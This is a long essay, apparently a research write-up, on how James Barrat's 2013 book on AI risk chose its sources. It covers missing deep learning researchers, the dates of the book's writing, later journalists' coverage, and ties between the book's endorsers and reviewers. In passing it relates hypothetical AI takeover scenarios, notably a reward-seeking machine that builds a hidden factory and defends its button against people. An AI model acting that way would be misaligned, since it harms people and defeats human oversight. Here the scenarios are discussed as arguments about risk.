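Barrat then turns to Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, who he says pioneered handwriting recognition with neural networks. Barrat could as easily have chosen Yann LeCun, whose networks at Bell Labs learned to read handwritten digits around 1990 and were reading a sizeable share of American bank cheques by the end of the 1990s. But Hawkins had also founded Numenta to "crack AGI", as Barrat puts it. Barrat then discusses Dileep George, who had left Numenta to run a similar company, Vicarious.

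His last example was Stephen Grossberg of Boston University (Barrat spells the name "Steven"), an eminent scientist who had been modelling the brain mathematically for half a century. Grossberg worked out what each region of the cerebral cortex does, built a neural network to imitate it, and was looking for ways to link the networks. Barrat reports that some people in the field thought this could lead to AGI.

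Hawkins, George, Grossberg and Ray Kurzweil all hoped to create intelligence by finding out how the brain produces it. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil praised Hawkins and George's model of the cortex and proposed his own, with about 300 million pattern recognisers. Deep learning researchers borrowed from the brain more loosely and judged a network mainly by how well it did its task.

### Which names are missing

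Seven people would have been obvious sources on deep learning. Hinton, LeCun (by then at New York University) and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for developing it. Andrew Ng of Stanford helped start Google's deep learning project in 2011. Jürgen Schmidhuber ran a leading neural network laboratory in Switzerland. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were two of the three founders of DeepMind.

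None of them appears in the extract that Barrat published from the chapter on Good. The best evidence for the rest of the book is a website run by the programmer Edward Betts, which tags books with terms that occur in them. Barrat's book has dozens of tags, including Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Peter Thiel, but not Hinton, Hassabis, DeepMind, "deep learning" or "backpropagation". Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out nine months later, has tags for Hinton, Hassabis and backpropagation, but it also lacks one for "deep learning".

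A missing tag does not prove that a name is absent from a book. Barrat's book has no tag for Yudkowsky or Omohundro, its two most important sources. *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford's 2018 collection of interviews, has a chapter on each of LeCun, Bengio and Ng but no tag for any of them, so tags can't settle whether Barrat mentions them. Barrat's tags do include Google X, the laboratory where Ng's project began, so Ng may well come up in passing. Hinton and Hassabis are probably missing from Barrat's book, and the other five are at most minor figures in it.

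The evidence is firmer for Itamar Arel, a deep learning researcher at the University of Tennessee who was also active among AGI researchers. The book's index has no entry for him, going directly from "Arecibo message" to "Aristotle".

### The seven organisations

Barrat says the seven organisations he lists in his first chapter were working on "cognitive architectures", which some of their makers hoped would reach human-level intelligence within little more than a decade. The term means a design for a whole mind, with parts for perception, memory, planning and so on, so it fits Novamente very well but Google rather badly.

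| Organisation | Who ran it around 2012 | Approach | Tie to Barrat's sources | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycorp | Douglas Lenat | Writing common-sense knowledge into a database by hand | Robin Hanson had defended the project against Yudkowsky in 2008 | Lenat died in 2023 with the goal unmet |
| Google | Larry Page | Machine learning on very large amounts of data | Peter Norvig; Kurzweil from December 2012 | Bought Hinton's company in 2013 and DeepMind in 2014 |
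| Novamente | Ben Goertzel | Combining several methods in one architecture | Goertzel himself | Goertzel carried on through OpenCog and, from 2017, SingularityNET |
| Numenta | Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky | Copying the neocortex | Kurzweil admired its theory | Hawkins published a new theory of the cortex in 2021 |
| Self-Aware Systems | Steve Omohundro | Designing rational, self-improving systems | Omohundro himself | Omohundro turned increasingly to AI safety |
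| Vicarious | Dileep George and Scott Phoenix | Vision software modelled on the brain | Early money from Thiel's venture fund | A robotics company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, bought it in 2022 |
| DARPA | Regina Dugan, then Arati Prabhakar | Paying others to do research, including on brain-like chips | None known | Remains a major funder of AI research |

Omohundro's affiliation with Self-Aware Systems may have been out of date by the time Barrat finished his book. In *Rationally-Shaped Minds*, a July 2011 presentation at Monash University in Australia, Omohundro (2011) listed himself as president of a different company, Omai Systems.

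Barrat did well to notice Numenta and Vicarious, two companies outside the AI-risk circle that were trying to learn from the brain, but he apparently missed DeepMind, the most important of the three. Chris Eliasmith's essay *On the Eve of Artificial Minds* (2015) later grouped them together as start-ups working on brain-inspired computing, and mentioned that Google had just paid $400 million for DeepMind.

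His list could also have led him to deep learning by another route. DARPA had launched a research programme called Deep Learning in 2009, which funded LeCun among others, and Google began its own project two years later. A reporter who asked either organisation about its most promising AI work might well have heard about neural networks, although not all of Google's thousands of engineers would have given that answer.

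### Norvig's denial

Barrat disbelieved Norvig's denial that Google had an AGI project because, according to McCluskey, Google considered something like AGI desirable. AGI researchers had long suspected that Google had such a project. Goertzel (2007) explained in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* that the suspicion arose because Google had hired many people with doctorates in AI, had plenty of money and computers, and had a co-founder, Larry Page, who liked to talk about an ultimate search engine that would understand everything in the world. Page had said that some people could call that artificial intelligence.

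When Goertzel visited Google that May to give a talk, he raised the rumour with Norvig, who answered with a joke while introducing him. As Goertzel remembered it, Norvig said that Page had once asked whether Google should be doing something about "strong AI". Norvig had therefore opened the project planning software and extended the schedule far enough to enter human-level intelligence for 2030. Within an hour a colleague had added the Macintosh version, due 90 days later.

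Goertzel believed that Google was not seriously trying to build AGI. He had hoped to find evidence against this view but found none. He wrote that if he was wrong, either dozens of Google's scientists were very good actors or the project was hidden in some place like "Google Irkutsk". He thought both unlikely. He predicted that if Google ever got an AGI, "they will buy it rather than build it".

In January 2014, three months after Barrat's book came out, Google bought DeepMind, a company founded to build general intelligence. Barrat was right that Google wanted AGI and would spend heavily to get it, which many people at the time would have found far-fetched. But the purchase fits Goertzel's prediction better than Barrat's inference. A company with a serious secret project would have less need to buy a rival, so the purchase is weak evidence that Norvig had been telling the truth.

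Public reporting offered better evidence for Barrat's suspicion than Page's ambitions did. In June 2012 John Markoff reported in the *New York Times* that Google had connected 16,000 processor cores into a neural network and shown it ten million still images from YouTube videos. Part of the network had come to respond to cats without being told what a cat was. Google did not describe this as AGI, but it was a large investment in a general method of learning, and the researchers were happy to talk to a reporter about it.

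### The dates

The table sets Barrat's work on the book beside events in deep learning. Where his progress is uncertain, it gives the likeliest stage.

| Date | Barrat's book | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Early research | Hassabis and Legg speak at the Singularity Summit and found DeepMind soon afterwards |
| June 2011 | Barrat consults a web page that his endnotes cite | Legg and Schmidhuber answer a blogger's questions about the risks of AI |
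| August 2011 | Barrat attends the AGI conference at Google's headquarters | A network from Schmidhuber's laboratory wins a traffic-sign contest in nearby San Jose |
| November 2011 | Barrat is still consulting web pages for his endnotes | Google's deep learning project is under way |
| June 2012 | Probably writing | The *New York Times* reports on Google's cat network |
| October 2012 | Probably writing or revising | The Toronto team wins the ImageNet contest |
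| Early 2013 | Barrat changes the Singularity Institute's name to MIRI | Google buys the company that Hinton had formed with his two students |
| October 2013 | Publication | |
| January 2014 | | Google buys DeepMind |

Barrat therefore did most of his research before the ImageNet result, but he was still editing the text after 30 January 2013, when the institute took its new name. By then the result was more than three months old. Adding a chapter would have taken much more work than updating a name, because it would have required new interviews, and it would probably have delayed publication. But he had time to add at least a paragraph if anyone had told him the result was important.

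The August 2011 conference was Barrat's best opportunity to reach deep learning researchers. In his book, he describes going to Google's headquarters and surveying "about two hundred computer scientists" on when AGI would arrive. The survey, which he ran with Goertzel, drew only 60 replies, and by his own account some attendees were just deeply interested in the subject. Schmidhuber was one of three editors of the conference proceedings.

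During the same week, neural network researchers were holding a much larger conference a short drive away in San Jose, which included a contest to recognise photographs of German traffic signs. The network from Schmidhuber's laboratory got about 0.5% of them wrong, while human volunteers got a little over 1% wrong. The task was narrow and few people outside the field heard about it, but a reporter could have found deep networks doing something remarkable without waiting for ImageNet.

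### People who could have introduced him

Shane Legg had ties to nearly everyone Barrat was talking to. Around 2000 he worked for Goertzel at an earlier AI company, and later suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" to him. His doctoral thesis at Schmidhuber's institute, *Machine Super Intelligence*, won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. *Interview with Shane Legg*, an early interview by Despres, lists his interests at the time, which included neural networks for prediction and control and "issues surrounding the safety of advanced artificial intelligence".

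Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Summit. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder and MIRI donor, also invested. When Google bought the company, readers of *LessWrong* discussed the news under the title *Google may be trying to take over the world*. One of them pointed out that Legg knew about the risks of AI and that Tallinn was connected with DeepMind, and supposed that the two would raise their fears with Google. By then Tallinn had also given Barrat's book a favorable blurb, which is still on Macmillan's page for the book.

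DeepMind was hard to approach. It said very little in public before the sale, and its website was almost empty. But Legg was willing to talk about danger. In June 2011 he answered a list of questions from Alexander Kruel, a German blogger who was writing to AI researchers and posting their replies on *LessWrong*. Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. He said he didn't know how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity soon afterwards, and that it might be 5% or 50%. He still considered AI the greatest risk to human survival this century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease.

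These answers would have been extremely useful to Barrat because they came from someone who was building general AI with neural networks, had funding and thought it might kill everyone. Legg was also much less certain than Barrat about the outcome, so readers would have seen that someone could take the danger seriously without thinking doom was likely. At the end of that year, Legg predicted that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" with basic vision, movement and language, and that nearly all of these abilities would be learned instead of programmed. Barrat's Busy Child, by contrast, gets smarter by rewriting its own code.

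Schmidhuber answered Kruel in the same month. He thought any attempt to ensure that all AIs were provably friendly was doomed. Once somebody published a workable recipe for self-improving AI, he argued, many users would give it many different goals, some of which would conflict with human ones. The objection does not depend on dismissing the danger, and it is a serious one for Yudkowsky's programme, because a careful team could build a friendly machine without stopping a less careful team from copying the recipe.

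Itamar Arel would have been an even better fit for Barrat's argument. He had co-written a survey of deep learning in 2010 and worked with Goertzel on plans for AGI research. In "The Threat of a Reward-Driven Adversarial Artificial General Intelligence," a chapter in the 2012 scholarly collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, he argued that a machine that learned by seeking rewards would inevitably come into conflict with people. He also suggested that AGI might come from combining deep learning, for perception, with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. DeepMind used this combination in December 2013 to teach a program to play Atari games.

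The contents page of the collection, *Essays & Commentary*, lists Arel and Schmidhuber alongside Yudkowsky, Omohundro, Muehlhauser and Goertzel, so anyone checking what Barrat's main sources had recently published would have come across both names. Arel's university, in Knoxville, is also less than an hour's drive from the end of the interstate that Barrat took to visit Good's friends in Blacksburg.

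### Bad timing, closed doors or not asking

Bad timing explains why Barrat's book says little or nothing about the ImageNet result. It also helps explain why neural networks did not seem urgent, since most AI researchers in 2010 and 2011 did not expect them to take over the field. But it doesn't explain why deep learning researchers are missing from the book, because Hinton, LeCun and Bengio had been publishing for more than twenty years, and Legg and Arel had both connected learning machines with danger while Barrat was still doing interviews.

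Inaccessibility explains their absence even less. DeepMind and Google X were secretive, but most of the other researchers were professors with public e-mail addresses. In the autumn of 2011 Ng taught machine learning, including neural networks, in a free online course that attracted about 100,000 people. Hinton offered one on neural networks a year later. They might have refused to discuss human extinction with a filmmaker. Hinton was willing to talk to a journalist about the dangers of AI in 2015, but by then the subject had become more respectable. The replies to Kruel are better evidence, because he had no book contract or institution behind him and still got answers from two of the seven by writing to them.

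Deep learning researchers are probably absent because Barrat did not ask them. He has described the trouble he took to reach Yudkowsky, but his accounts of his reporting do not mention a deep learning researcher who turned him down. However, he says he interviewed people who made voice and face recognition software, without naming them. Speech recognition was one of the first industries to adopt deep networks, so some of those engineers may have used the method, and perhaps even told him about it. If they told him, he did not treat it as important enough to pursue.

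He had some excuse, because the people explaining AI to him divided it into narrow systems and AGI, and deep learning seemed to belong with the narrow ones. Craft (2012) made the same division at about the same time in *Stronger*, a master's thesis in science writing at MIT. Craft described Siri, Watson and Google as narrow systems with nothing like a child's all-purpose intelligence, and turned instead to a small community with larger ambitions. A program that labelled photographs was just as narrow in what it did, so a writer could see that it mattered for AGI only by paying attention to how it learned.

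Barrat's sources gave him little reason to seek out deep learning researchers. In 2008 Yudkowsky had criticised people who hoped to build intelligence without understanding it, citing neural networks as one example. Goertzel wrote in 2007 that AGI was a "deep conceptual problem" that great coding and lots of data would not solve, and he quoted a friend who expected Google to produce only a "cute toolbox" of clever algorithms. Goertzel took deep learning seriously enough to work with Arel, and could easily have introduced Barrat to him. But he wanted Arel's networks mainly to handle perception, and expected the rest of the mind to come from OpenCog.

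## Whom other journalists interviewed in 2014 and 2015

At least one journalist, Ross Andersen, had noticed Geoffrey Hinton's work before Barrat's book came out. Andersen spent a week in Oxford in December 2012 and wrote about it in *Omens* (2013), for the magazine *Aeon*. He knew that Hinton's team had made what he called a huge breakthrough in "deep machine learning". To find out whether it was a reason to worry, he asked Daniel Dewey, who studied the dangers of superintelligence at the Future of Humanity Institute, rather than Hinton.

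### Reporting from inside the AI-risk circle

Everyone Andersen quotes from his own interviews had a post or an affiliation at the institute. He visited a natural history museum with Nick Bostrom, had tea with Dewey, and talked to Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord. He had also met Robin Hanson for lunch in Washington. When Andersen asked about Hinton, Dewey said that the really impressive work was hidden away in AI journals, and described a University of Alberta program that had learned to play a three-dimensional version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. Dewey was a reasonable person to ask, since he had studied computer science and worked as an engineer at Google. But Andersen didn't tell readers what Hinton's networks did or what Hinton thought of the danger.

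Dewey gave Andersen a better example of a goal going wrong than any in Barrat's opening chapter. He described a machine that answers engineering questions and has a button on its side, which people press whenever it gets one right. Its goal is to collect as many presses as possible over the whole future. At first it gives helpful answers, because they earn presses. Then somebody asks it to cure a rare disease, and it supplies a gene sequence that actually builds a tiny factory under its control. It uses the factory to protect the button from every possible threat, including people. The ending is much like the Busy Child's, but here readers can see how a sensible-looking reward leads to it.

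The researchers were also more tentative than Barrat. Dewey would not say that AI was humanity's biggest risk and called the idea "a hypothesis we are holding lightly". Ord was dividing his time between work on human extinction and global poverty because he had not decided which mattered more. The Future of Humanity Institute was evidently happy with the essay, since it advertised it on its website and mentioned its popularity.

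Sam Frank met his first source, Michael Vassar, by chance at a New York conference on immortality in June 2013. Vassar, who had left the Singularity Institute the year before, approached him and asked what he thought of the last talk. Frank's report, *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Harper's, 2015), describes the introductions that followed. A month later he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky at MIRI's office in Berkeley, and the next day he joined a long-weekend workshop at the Center for Applied Rationality.

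This was close to Barrat's route, but Frank was curious about these people as a political movement. He was a democratic socialist whom the police had arrested during Occupy Wall Street, and he distrusted their faith in markets and in a gifted elite. Because he treated them as a community to describe, he had less need to rely on them as experts, and he told readers that people who studied AI disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion was possible. He did not say who disagreed or why. He also reported a 2013 survey in which 1,636 readers of *LessWrong* judged which catastrophes were most likely to kill most of humanity by 2100. Unfriendly AI came third, after an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse.

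One of Frank's roommates at the workshop was a Google scientist who worked on neural networks, the field that Barrat missed. The scientist told Frank that the others were the nicest people you could meet, then wondered whether effective, rational people would be there at all. The Harper's article includes nothing else from him, and so nothing about what he thought of AI.

### How the pool widened

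The subject became much more respectable in 2014. That May, Stephen Hawking wrote an article for the *Independent* with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They warned that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction might be a historic mistake. Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously* reproduces an extract in which they complained that hardly anyone outside four small institutes did serious research on the problem. The four were MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute near Boston. The MIRI donor Jaan Tallinn had helped to found the last two.

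CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, which publicised the article, pointed out that three of the four scientists advised the Cambridge centre. Readers who didn't know this might have taken all four for outsiders who had reached the same conclusion independently. Joining such a board is natural for a worried scientist and was not improper, but it makes the article weaker evidence of independent agreement. Russell was the most important addition because he had co-written the standard AI textbook and could judge the argument as a specialist.

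Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed that summer. In *The Doomsday Invention*, his *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) describes the book as an attempt to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to ideas from the margins of academic life. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Elon Musk promoted it on Twitter, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He later pledged $10 million for AI safety research.

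AI researchers had already discussed the long-term danger in 2009, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the field's main professional association, brought a group of them to Asilomar in California. Most doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion. Nobody could say how intelligence would grow in a machine, whether it had an upper limit, or whether a program could rewrite itself without breaking down. David McAllester, who led the panel on long-term questions, thought the idea deserved attention anyway, because he was not willing to say he was 99% certain that people were safe for fifty years. But Bart Selman, a co-organiser, told Khatchadourian that the group generally found the idea interesting but academic, because they thought it wasn't going to happen.

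In January 2015 Tegmark hosted a closed meeting in Puerto Rico for the Future of Life Institute, where AI researchers and legal scholars met people who worked on AI safety, including Bostrom. Tegmark recalled that somebody had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights, but by the time Bostrom's session began the participants were ready to listen to one another. The meeting led to an open letter in favor of more research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, five of the deep learning researchers who were absent or nearly absent from Barrat's book.

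The letter was mild and did not mention extinction, so signing it did not commit anyone to Bostrom's argument. Khatchadourian found that most researchers were still more concerned with privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. Bostrom feared that such concerns would crowd out the longer-term ones. Still, a reporter could now ask a machine learning researcher about superintelligence without seeming eccentric. Deep learning had also helped, by producing results sooner than many researchers had expected.

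### Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom

Khatchadourian quotes fifteen people he spoke with. Bostrom, Sandberg and Ord worked at the Oxford institute, and Daniel Hill was a friend of Bostrom's from graduate school. Nine were AI scientists: Horvitz, McAllester, Selman, Russell, Hinton, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Tomaso Poggio of MIT, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, and Edward Feigenbaum, a retired Stanford professor. The other two were Tegmark and Jaron Lanier, a Microsoft researcher and writer. Khatchadourian also heard Hassabis speak. He does not name Barrat or Yudkowsky, and refers to Yudkowsky only as the main founder of the Singularity Institute.

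Some of these people rejected the whole subject. Lanier thought the argument was really about religion, and Feigenbaum said that AI was "eons away". Etzioni had called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", but he agreed with Bostrom that the field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions. He had looked into them decades earlier and found the problem too remote to think about productively. He thought that much of the disagreement was about time scale, and that no responsible person expected anything remotely like true AI within five to ten years.

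Peter McCluskey had complained that Barrat was not curious enough about why experts disagreed. From Etzioni's answer, readers can see exactly which step he rejected and compare it with Russell's reply. Russell told Khatchadourian about Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who in 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard read the remark in a newspaper, went for a walk, somewhat irritated, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One such story is poor evidence that AI will arrive soon, but it is a better argument against postponing all preparation until experts can see the breakthrough coming.

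In October 2014 Poggio said in an interview that describing the content of a picture was among the hardest things to ask of a machine, and that it would take at least twenty more years of research. A month later Google announced a deep network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". When Khatchadourian asked about this, Poggio replied that the program was only associating objects with words and did not understand the picture. But he admitted that human intelligence might be the same thing, in which case he was wrong, and asked how anyone could decide.

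The risk looks different in this exchange than in Barrat's account, where the Busy Child becomes dangerous by secretly rewriting its own code. Google's network surprised a leading researcher even though it improved in public, through ordinary training on large amounts of data. A reader might reasonably conclude that experts could badly misjudge progress even if no machine ever redesigned itself.

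Bostrom talked with Hinton at a conference at the Royal Society in London. Earlier that day, an audience member had told Bostrom that people could not even control computer worms and should not expect to contain AI. Bostrom replied with some frustration that one camp thought control was hopeless and another thought it would be easy, so neither saw a reason to work on it. As the conference ended, Hinton told Bostrom that he did not expect AI before 2070 and that he was in the hopeless camp. He thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet."

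Khatchadourian then asked Hinton whether people could control an AI. Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has prepared her for it, but that less intelligent things otherwise do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton differed from both main groups in Barrat's book. He shared the AI-risk circle's pessimism about control, but he expected AI much later than most AGI researchers did, and his first worry was about governments. His answer about discovery also bears on one of Barrat's questions, why anyone would build such machines. Hinton recognized the danger but, by his own account, could not resist the work, a different motive from the optimism or greed that Barrat's readers could have assumed.

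The conversation was short and ended when another scientist called everyone to drinks. Khatchadourian was there only because he was following Bostrom, but by 2015 that gave a reporter access to more people. A reporter who followed Bostrom for a few days in 2012 met his colleagues at the institute, while one who did so in 2015 also met Hinton and heard Hassabis. Khatchadourian worked hard to find dissenters, but his job was much easier than Barrat's had been.

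### Ford, Markoff and Chace

Martin Ford owned a software company in Silicon Valley. According to Five Books' *Rise of the Robots*, the programs he worked with were improving so quickly that he began to wonder when they would take people's jobs. His book of that name (2015) is mainly about unemployment. He argues that narrow AI is enough to cause it, because a computer that can do the particular things a worker is paid for can replace that worker even if it lacks general intelligence.

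Ford's passage on superintelligence, which a language textbook adapts as *Super-Intelligence and the Singularity*, relies on published sources, including Hawking's article, Barrat's survey, books and articles by believers in the Singularity, and remarks by critics such as Noam Chomsky and Steven Pinker. Ford also cites an October 2013 blog post in which LeCun, a leading deep learning researcher, warned that exaggerated promises had "killed" AI about four times in fifty years. He concludes that something like the Singularity is possible but far from inevitable.

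Relying on written sources can also introduce errors. Ford describes Barrat's survey at the 2011 AGI conference as covering about two hundred researchers and reports that only 2% thought AGI would never arrive. Only sixty people had answered, so the 2% was one person. Ford also writes that AI researchers generally accept that a human-level machine would eventually try to improve its own design. Steve Omohundro had argued this, and people in the AI-risk circle accepted it, but most of the researchers at Asilomar had doubted that the process would amount to an intelligence explosion. Ford later interviewed many of the leading researchers for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018).

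John Markoff had covered technology for the *New York Times* for almost thirty years, according to Robohub's *Turning the lens on robotics reporting* (2016), and had reported on the Asilomar meeting in 2009. His book *Machines of Loving Grace* is largely about the people who built AI and robots, including the researchers who revived neural networks. He had known many of his subjects for years and did not need Bostrom or Barrat to introduce him to anyone.

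In a radio interview excerpted in *John Markoff* (2015), Markoff traced his main question to two laboratories on either side of Stanford University in the mid-1960s. In one, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", hoped to build machines that could do what people do. In the other, Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to make people more capable. Hanson had cited Engelbart's career as evidence against a hard takeoff, but for Markoff, Engelbart represented a choice that designers still had between replacing people and helping them.

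In *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners* (2015), a short essay for the website Edge, Markoff wrote that there was no evidence that machines were about to think as humans do. He still expected AI to imitate much of what people did, and he worried about how dealing with such machines all day would affect their users. This usefully corrects Barrat's focus on a single escaped machine but does little to address his concern, because a designer who chooses to help people instead of replacing them could still build a system whose goals go wrong.

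Calum Chace, a British novelist, covered both superintelligence and unemployment in *Surviving AI* (2015). He seems to have worked mostly from published books and articles, relying especially on Bostrom for the dangers of superintelligence. The book gives newcomers a fair introduction to the debate, but it adds little to Bostrom's evidence about what AI researchers thought.

### Tim Urban's reading

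In January 2015 Tim Urban published a long two-part article on superintelligence on his popular blog, Wait But Why. He wrote as an enthusiastic amateur reporting on his reading, and drew heavily on Bostrom, Barrat, Yudkowsky and Ray Kurzweil. He borrowed Barrat's abbreviation, ASI, and Barrat's comparison of warnings about AI to a government health agency's warnings about vampires.

Urban named Paul Allen, Gary Marcus and others who thought Kurzweil underestimated the difficulty, and he explained their point that each step toward intelligence might be much harder than the last. But he had no independent way of telling how common each opinion was. He took Müller and Bostrom's poll as the view of AI experts in general, although two thirds of the replies came from people at conferences the two men had helped organise. He then noted that Barrat's survey had produced similar dates, but this agreement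 is weaker evidence than it looks because both surveys included people who attended AGI conferences.

Urban also used the poll's combined medians to estimate when superintelligence would arrive. Respondents had estimated the chance that it would follow human-level AI within two years and within thirty. Urban guessed that the chance would reach 50% about twenty years after human-level AI, which is close to what a straight line between the two answers gives. He added those twenty years to the poll's date of 2040 for human-level AI and told his readers that the result, 2060, was the opinion at the centre of the expert community.

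The same method would give 2080 for the most-cited authors in the poll, who expected both steps to take longer. Khatchadourian gave 2050 as the poll's date for human-level AI, which matches the most-cited authors' answer but not the combined result. Both writers quoted the same small poll, but a reader of both articles could easily have taken their dates for two separate findings.

### One stock of ideas

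The table compares the writers' sources on superintelligence. "Read" means the writer used published work or surveys, and a dash means the group plays little or no part.

| Writer | AI-risk circle | AGI researchers | Mainstream AI, including deep learning | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat (2013) | Interviewed | Interviewed | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig and unnamed engineers | Interviews and reading |
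| Andersen (2013) | Interviewed | – | – | Interviews, nearly all in Oxford |
| Frank, in Harper's (2015) | Interviewed | – | One unnamed Google scientist | Interviews and attending events |
| Urban, in Wait But Why (2015) | Read | Read | Read, mainly in polls | Reading |
| Ford (2015) | Read | Read, in Barrat's survey | Read, including LeCun | Reading |
| Markoff (2015) | Marginal | – | Interviewed over many years | Long experience as a reporter |
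| Chace (2015) | Read | Read | Read | Mostly reading |
| Khatchadourian (2015) | Interviewed | – | Nine scientists interviewed | Interviews and observation |

The writers' ideas varied much less than their sources did. Most of them explained the intelligence explosion, and most warned that a machine could do terrible harm while pursuing a harmless goal. Frank used Bostrom's machine that turns everything into paperclips, and Andersen used Dewey's button. Bostrom gave Khatchadourian the example of a machine that is asked whether a DeLorean could travel through time and has the police impound one to find out. All three are versions of the argument Barrat had taken from Omohundro and Yudkowsky. Markoff was the main exception, because his question came from the history of computing.

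The wider pool of interviewees changed who judged the argument more than it changed the argument. Horvitz, for example, had been a friend of I. J. Good's. He told Khatchadourian that Good used to call many of his own notions "partly baked ideas", and that it was strange to see people outside the field study Good's paper on the intelligence explosion like a Bible. Barrat had gone to Virginia to find out what Good really thought, and came back with the note about extinction. Horvitz's recollection doesn't contradict the note, but it suggests that Good may have been less sure of the original idea than the people quoting him were.

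## Endorsements, reviews and what readers learned

Barrat's publisher printed endorsements from five people, all with ties to the book's subject. Macmillan's page for the book identifies each by a single job or achievement, so a buyer could spot some of these ties but not others.

| Endorser | Macmillan's description | Tie to the book's subject |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Vassar | Former president, Singularity Institute | Barrat interviewed him at home for the book |
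| Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director, MIRI | Ran the organisation behind many of the book's ideas |
| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype | Gave MIRI $100,000 in 2013; co-founded CSER |
| Huw Price | Co-founder of CSER | Launched the centre with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees |
| Bill Hibbard | Author of *Super-Intelligent Machines* | Won a Singularity Institute prize in December 2012 |

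Publishers routinely ask an author's contacts for praise, and readers don't expect the endorsements on a book's back cover to be neutral. Still, someone browsing in a shop would have taken Tallinn for a successful programmer with no stake in the matter. Vassar called the book "A Silent Spring for the twenty-first century", after Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, without mentioning that he appears in it.

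Of the five, Hibbard came closest to being a working scientist with an independent view. He was an emeritus researcher at the University of Wisconsin's space science centre, and Yudkowsky had criticised one of his earlier safety proposals in print. But Hobson's *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize* (2012) reports that the Singularity Institute gave him its prize at the AGI meeting in Oxford for a paper on avoiding unintended AI behaviour. Hibbard described himself there as "part of a community studying potential dangers of AI".

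None of the five was a machine learning researcher. Buyers would have learned more from an endorsement by Peter Norvig or Rodney Brooks, who both appear in the book, though perhaps neither would have agreed to write one. The London Review Bookshop still listed Tallinn's endorsement first when it advertised the 2023 British edition. Tallinn also endorsed Barrat's later book, *The Intelligence Explosion*, as did Steve Omohundro.

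### Muehlhauser and Baum

Muehlhauser also reviewed the book. He said Barrat had interviewed "the relevant experts", and he asked readers to post their own reviews and consider funding MIRI.

Muehlhauser was open about running MIRI, so readers could allow for his interest in the book's success. They would have found it harder to judge whether the people Barrat talked to were "relevant", as Muehlhauser called them. Yudkowsky and Omohundro were relevant to the question of how a superintelligent machine would behave, but less so to when or how engineers would build one. Muehlhauser was in effect vouching for Barrat's choice of sources when several of them were his own colleagues and advisers.

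Seth Baum handled the same problem better. Near the start of his Scientific American review, he disclosed that he knew Barrat personally, that Barrat had sent him a free copy in the hope of a review, that the book cited his research, and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. He then wrote that he was "not so sure" about Barrat's conviction that people were headed for trouble. He thought AI might prove less transformative than Barrat expected, but that even an outside chance deserved attention, and he considered the danger much more probable than a major asteroid impact.

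Baum praised Barrat for interviewing "a breadth of leading AI researchers and analysts". He knew that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of a takeover, but he did not ask how many of Barrat's interviewees shared that view. Yahoo News reprinted the review, according to Baum's own organisation, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, so one of the most widely available assessments of the book came from someone whose work the book cited.

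### Reviewers outside the circle

As far as is known, none of the other reviewers worked for, advised or funded MIRI. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote the most searching of their reviews, which appeared in the *New Yorker* in October 2013. The Oxford Martin School, which housed the Future of Humanity Institute, republished it. The Singularity Institute (2009) listed Marcus among the speakers at that year's Summit, where, according to The New Atlantis (2009), he talked about the flaws of the human mind. This gave him a slight connection to the book's sources, but one talk did not make him part of the AI-risk circle.

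Marcus told readers that Barrat had borrowed his core argument from Omohundro, which almost no other reviewer made clear. He thought Barrat presumed too glibly that a robot clever enough to play chess might want to build a spaceship, when Deep Blue had not "shown the slightest interest in acquiring resources". This is a fair complaint about the chess slogan, but it only partly answers Omohundro, who had limited his claim to sufficiently advanced systems. Marcus then conceded that the danger could still be real, because machines' goals might change as they grew smarter. Omohundro had argued almost the reverse, that a clever machine would guard its goals.

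He was also the reviewer best placed to notice that the book contained little or nothing about deep learning or Geoffrey Hinton, since he had written a sceptical *New Yorker* article about deep learning and Hinton's work in November 2012. His review of the book a year later did not mention the omission. He doubted that deep learning would lead to general intelligence, so he may not have seen the omission as a fault.

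Matt Miller, a *Washington Post* columnist, was much more enthusiastic. In *Artificial intelligence*, Miller (2013) assured readers that the people worried about AI were not cranks, and offered Tallinn and Martin Rees as proof. Rees was an eminent scientist, and Miller was right that such people deserved a hearing. But in trying to check whether the subject was respectable, Miller had relied on the same few people who were connected to the book. Tallinn had endorsed it and funded its main subject, and the centre that he and Rees had launched supplied another endorser, Price.

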